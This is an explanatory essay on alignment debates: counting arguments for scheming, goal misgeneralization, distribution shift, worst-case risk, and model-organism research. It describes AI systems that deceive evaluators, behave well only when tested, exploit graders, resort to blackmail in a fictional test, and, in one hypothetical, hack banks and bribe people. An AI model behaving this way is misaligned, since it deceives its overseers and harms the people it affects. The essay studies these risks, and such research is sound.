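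A goal realist would look inside a model for its objective, while Belrose and Pope would study the behavior illustrated in the training data and ask which patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations. Researchers could test the two views on a particular model by altering the part they believe represents its goal. Goal realism would be a useful description of that model if its behavior then changed consistently across unrelated tasks, and reductionism would fit better if the behavior changed in only a few contexts. The experiments on persona features gave mixed results, since some features had broad effects but none reproduced the whole pattern of misbehavior.

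The answer may also depend on how developers train a model. Hubinger, now at Anthropic, described a partial change of mind in *Alignment Remains a Hard, Unsolved Problem* (2025). In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that pretraining alone would cause a catastrophic problem at 5 to 10 percent. Larger pretrained models continued to behave like predictors rather than agents, and by November 2025 Hubinger had lowered the estimate to 1 to 5 percent. Hubinger still worried most about reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a company, because training on them rewards coherent planning and acquiring resources. The 2024 estimate for that danger was 20 to 25 percent.

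### Can counting possible goals predict what training produces?

A system that has goals may still have the intended ones. One argument that it probably won't comes from Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. This means there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

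Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning implies that neural networks can't generalize at all. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers, where each problem has 19,999 possible answers. Nearly all the functions that fit the training problems get most of the others wrong, so if counting were a good guide, training would almost never produce a network that can add. In practice, trained networks do generalize to new problems.

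Such bad solutions do exist. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately searched for them by rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. They found networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that scored below 53 percent on a test where guessing scores 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 percent. The bad networks often had weights similar to those of the good ones, but ordinary training did not produce them.

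Defenders of counting arguments, including Hubinger, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A simple function can correspond to many more networks than a complicated one, because it leaves more of the network free to vary. For example, suppose each program is a string of 20 bits, and training chooses at random among the strings that fit the data. A program that has learned the rule for addition needs 5 particular bits, and the other 15 can be anything. A program that has memorized the training answers needs 12 particular bits, and 6 of its other 8 bits determine its answers to new problems.

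| | Possible behaviors on new problems | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned the rule** | 1 | $2^{15}=32{,}768$ |
| **Memorized the answers** | $2^6=64$ | $2^8=256$ |

Counting behaviors favors memorization by 64 to 1, but counting programs favors the rule by 128 to 1. So a counting argument doesn't necessarily imply that networks fail to generalize.

Steven Byrnes, in a reply to Belrose and Pope, uses this idea to restore the argument about schemers. "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and if nothing specifies the rest, the goal could be anything. In the 20-bit example, suppose any capable planner needs 10 particular bits and the goal of helpfulness needs 5 more. That leaves 5 bits free, so there are 32 helpful programs. A schemer's goal can be anything, so if deception needs no extra bits, there are 1,024 schemers. But if the machinery for deception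 needs 8 more bits, there are only 4.

Byrnes argues that people discussing powerful AI already assume it can plan and deceive, so the argument shouldn't include an extra penalty for that ability. Byrnes concedes that deception takes more computation than honesty, which would count against schemers, perhaps only slightly, if training favors fast programs. Nobody has measured these penalties for a real network, and they decide the result in the example.

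One reviewer gave the essay a "very grudging" +9 for its central point, then lowered the score to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment. The reviewer still doubted that counting adds anything once simplicity determines the weights, and used CoinRun as evidence. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of levels, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though an enormous number of strange rules would also have fit those levels. Byrnes replied that scheming is far beyond what a CoinRun agent can do, and agreed that counting arguments are negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule scheming out.

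*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that counting possible goals gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train real systems. It illustrates the problem with a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. "Random" has no single meaning until someone specifies the process, and the same is true of a randomly chosen goal. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable process. The reply was that legs would also be rare among all possible sets of DNA for an animal as intelligent as a mouse, yet evolution produces legs easily.

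Carlsmith defended counting arguments differently in reply to Belrose and Pope. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems sensible to spread suspicion widely before any evidence comes in, even though no random process chose the murderer. Carlsmith thinks critics of counting arguments need to explain why that is reasonable when similar reasoning about AI isn't. But Carlsmith also calls the version that seems most compelling "not especially principled", and limits it to goal-directed models trained on varied, long tasks.

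Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Hubinger's much higher estimate of 20 to 25 percent is for something different, the danger from heavy training on long tasks. Such training would directly reward some of the behavior Hubinger fears. Researchers who accept the counting argument have reason to look for schemers before any have appeared. Those who reject it would do better to study inductive biases, which its defenders also need to study to know what they should be counting.

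### Is competent pursuit of a wrong goal a distinct danger?

A competent system with a wrong goal can do more damage than a broken one. Shah and colleagues illustrate how serious this could become with an imagined AI trained to write software changes, which human programmers compare and, if they are good enough, accept by clicking a "merge" button. The AI learns the goal of getting people to click the button. At first, it does this best by writing useful code. Once it has learned enough about its situation, it finds that hacking banks and bribing people works better. Shah and colleagues consider this particular story quite implausible, but they know of no technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

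Researchers who favor the goal misgeneralization framing also argue that tests can fail to reveal a wrong goal. They compare a system that does its task as intended with one that has some other goal and can tell that its developers would shut it down for misbehaving. Both behave identically in training, even if the reward is perfect. Testers can usually expose an ordinary breakdown by creating the conditions that cause it, but the second system would have a reason to behave well in any test it recognized. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a system can have a faulty specification and also misgeneralize.

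Goal misgeneralization can be hard to distinguish from the effects of a flawed training signal. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give informative answers because its training included few harmful questions. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training signal may have favored the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Cases like this support Turner's argument that researchers should ask how a system will generalize rather than first sort its failures into two kinds.

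A different objection is that very capable systems may fail erratically instead of pursuing anything. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) turns this into a measurement. It uses a standard division of error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the error that stays the same when a model repeats a task, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the error that changes between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance. A system that steadily pursues a wrong goal should have a low share, whereas failures with a high share are more like industrial accidents.

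In a simplified CoinRun, let one agent always stop 10 steps past the coin, and let another stop 10 steps short or 10 steps past equally often. Their average squared errors are the same:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence | Error after averaging four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 10 steps past** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| **10 steps short or past** | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 25 |

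Averaging independent attempts reduces erratic errors (variance) but not consistent ones (bias). If future failures are mostly erratic, developers should therefore invest in repeated attempts, cross-checks and the reliability engineering used in other industries. If they are mostly consistent, developers need to find out what goal the system is pursuing and change that goal.

*The Hot Mess of AI* builds on Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that behavior becomes less coherent as intelligence increases. In one synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. This is evidence against assuming that more capable systems will necessarily pursue a single goal more steadily. But a low share of variance doesn't prove that a system has a goal, because an agent that gets stuck at the same wall every time is also consistent. A system with a high share of variance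 can also be dangerous. Hubinger describes a model that sometimes behaves like a well-intentioned superintelligence and sometimes like a malicious one. Its behavior would be inconsistent between attempts, but any one malicious attempt could still be competent.

A competent system can also cause harm when its goal is right, as with the robot that cleans an office with factory materials. The stronger reasons to treat goal misgeneralization as a separate category are therefore the risk of deception and the need for different remedies. More capability would probably help the cleaning robot recognize its mistake, but, as Ngo and colleagues argued, it can make a system with a wrong goal more harmful. Researchers can use experiments to measure how often such failures occur in present systems, but not to determine how much effort a rare, deliberate failure deserves compared with a common accident.

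### Can developers sample deployment in advance?

Broader data is the natural remedy if developers can obtain examples of what a system will later encounter. Amodei and colleagues discuss one assumption that makes this easier, known as covariate shift:

$$p_0(y\mid x)=p^*(y\mid x)$$

Here $p_0$ describes training and $p^*$ describes deployment. The assumption is that the right answer $y$ for a given input $x$ stays the same and only the frequency of inputs changes. Developers who know the new frequencies can then correct for the change by weighting each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. If the coin were moved in 1 percent of CoinRun's training levels and half of its deployment levels, each training level with a moved coin would get a weight of 50.

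The assumption holds in the original CoinRun, but the correction still fails because no training level has a moved coin. The dispute is therefore more about whether the training data contains every kind of situation that matters than about whether the correct answer changes.

Shah and colleagues doubt that more varied training can prevent goal misgeneralization, because countless features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a world war, and developers can't vary them all. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before COVID-19. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where the user wants them, and in a pandemic it might try to talk the user out of a video call. They add that if one changed feature made a few powerful AI systems fail, those failures could push the world further from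 the training conditions and make other systems fail too.

A system can also create a distribution shift by its own actions. In one experiment, an agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, so developers could have sampled the relevant situations if they had thought to run the agent for longer.

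Another experiment had no such easy fix, because the agent learned continuously and could not start over. It earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting better always increased its reward. As it improved further, it cut down almost all the trees, then earned nearly zero reward for a long period before it learned to chop sustainably. When Shah and colleagues allowed regrowth to stop entirely, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover.

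Hubinger adds that capable models are getting better at telling when they are being evaluated. A test drawn from deployment is no longer a fair sample if the model can recognize it. Hubinger recommends evaluating models on real records of how AI researchers use them, but points out that past records differ systematically from future use.

The more optimistic position rests on evidence that networks already generalize well. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues showing that, across many tasks, performance on familiar data predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different. Belrose and Pope argue that training only has to produce good behavior in the situations a system is likely to encounter. That standard is reasonable where developers can say what those situations are. But Salaudeen and colleagues found large groups of images on which better performance on familiar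 data predicted worse performance, which shows that a good overall prediction can miss important failures.

Shah and colleagues suggest an experiment that would make the dispute more precise. Researchers could take many features that stayed fixed in training, vary each one at test time and record what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization. A very low fraction would support spending more on simulators and data. If the fraction were high, or rose as models became larger, that would strengthen the case for deference, monitoring and limits on what a system can do on its own. The experiment would still miss features that nobody thought to vary.

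### Should average or worst-case behavior decide?

A researcher can prefer the distribution-shift framing and still care more about rare disasters than about average accuracy. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) lists robustness and alignment as separate problems, but it defines the whole field as research that emphasizes long-term risks and long-tail risks (rare events with large effects). Benchmarks that report worst-group scores reflect a similar concern.

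One hypothetical system makes a minor mistake in 2 percent of tasks and loses 1 point each time. Another fails once in a million tasks and loses 10,000 points. The second has a lower average loss per task, 0.01 points compared with 0.02. A test of 1,000 tasks would probably include about 20 of the first system's mistakes, but it would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including a failure by the second.

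The average is a good guide if the points stand for money that a large company can afford to lose, but if 10,000 points stand for many deaths, most people would want to know much more before choosing the second system. Better tests could improve estimates of how often each failure happens, but they can't determine how much extra weight an irreversible loss should get. Researchers who build photo classifiers and those who worry about AI taking control may agree on every measurement and still choose different projects.

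Developers may also be unable to guarantee good behavior in the worst case, which is a practical argument against demanding it. Turner argues that an AI searching for plans that get the highest possible grade has reason to exploit any error in the grader, and is 95 percent confident that every grader will have such errors. Turner proposes not building an AI that cares about its grades. Similarly, parents try to raise a child who doesn't want to exploit their rules, rather than design rules that even a genius couldn't exploit. But developers would need some way to confirm that they had succeeded, and Turner regards controlling what an AI learns to value as the unsolved part of the problem.

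Shah and colleagues also accept that complete robustness may be impossible. They propose focusing on deception, where they expect the worst failures. A model that deceives its developers must contain some information that its actions aren't what they intended, or it would have no reason to hide them. Researchers could look for that information with interpretability tools or train other models to expose it. This makes the worst-case approach more practical, though Shah and colleagues warn that training against such tools might produce a model whose deception the tools can't detect.

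Researchers concerned with average performance tend to favor larger and more representative tests. Those concerned with the worst case favor deliberate searches for failures, such as regret-based training, along with monitoring and the ability to shut a system down. Many projects need both, but a laboratory's emphasis affects which results it would accept as a reason to delay a release.

### Does progress need a measurable benchmark?

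Hendrycks and colleagues describe their four problem areas, which also include monitoring and the safety of deployment, as ready for research. This is an important attraction of the robustness tradition, because a group can find out whether a new method works by testing it on a shared dataset. Critics say some arguments about learned goals offer no comparable test. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current training methods would give a powerful AI preferences very different from human ones. It objects that they present no theory that data could contradict. Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint about goal realism.

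Hubinger answers that developers are most likely to solve the problems that are easiest to measure. When a model blackmails someone in a fictional scenario, researchers can recreate the scenario, read the model's written reasoning and check whether a new training method helps. If all misalignment were like this, Hubinger would expect developers to succeed. The hard cases are models that hide their reasons well, and tasks so complex that people can't tell a good result from a bad one. A benchmark scored by people would be unreliable in those cases.

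Hubinger still wants researchers to run more tests. One proposal is to build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known flaw. In one project, Hubinger and other researchers trained a model on documents describing an AI that tries to please its reward model, the program that scores its answers. They then trained it to show some of the habits in those documents, and it acquired the others as well. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can measure how well an audit finds it, even when the model's ordinary behavior shows little sign of it.

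Results from planted flaws may not apply to accidental ones, which could be more deeply connected to a model's skills or harder to describe. Researchers can partly check this by testing the same methods on emergent misalignment, where they choose the training data but not the broad character that results. They can also use model organisms to test more speculative claims. In late 2025, Hubinger thought researchers could probably begin studying the effects of training on long tasks this way. If models trained on months of simulated business kept behaving well when they had no reason to think anyone was checking, that would count against his main worry.

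Turner and Hubinger disagree about whether inner alignment is a useful concept, but both want to predict how a given training method will generalize. Researchers could test such predictions by writing down, before training a model, how they expect it to behave in unfamiliar situations, then comparing these forecasts with the results. If one researcher reasoned from goals and another from the coverage of the training data, both could make forecasts for the same model, and greater accuracy would be evidence for the approach behind it.
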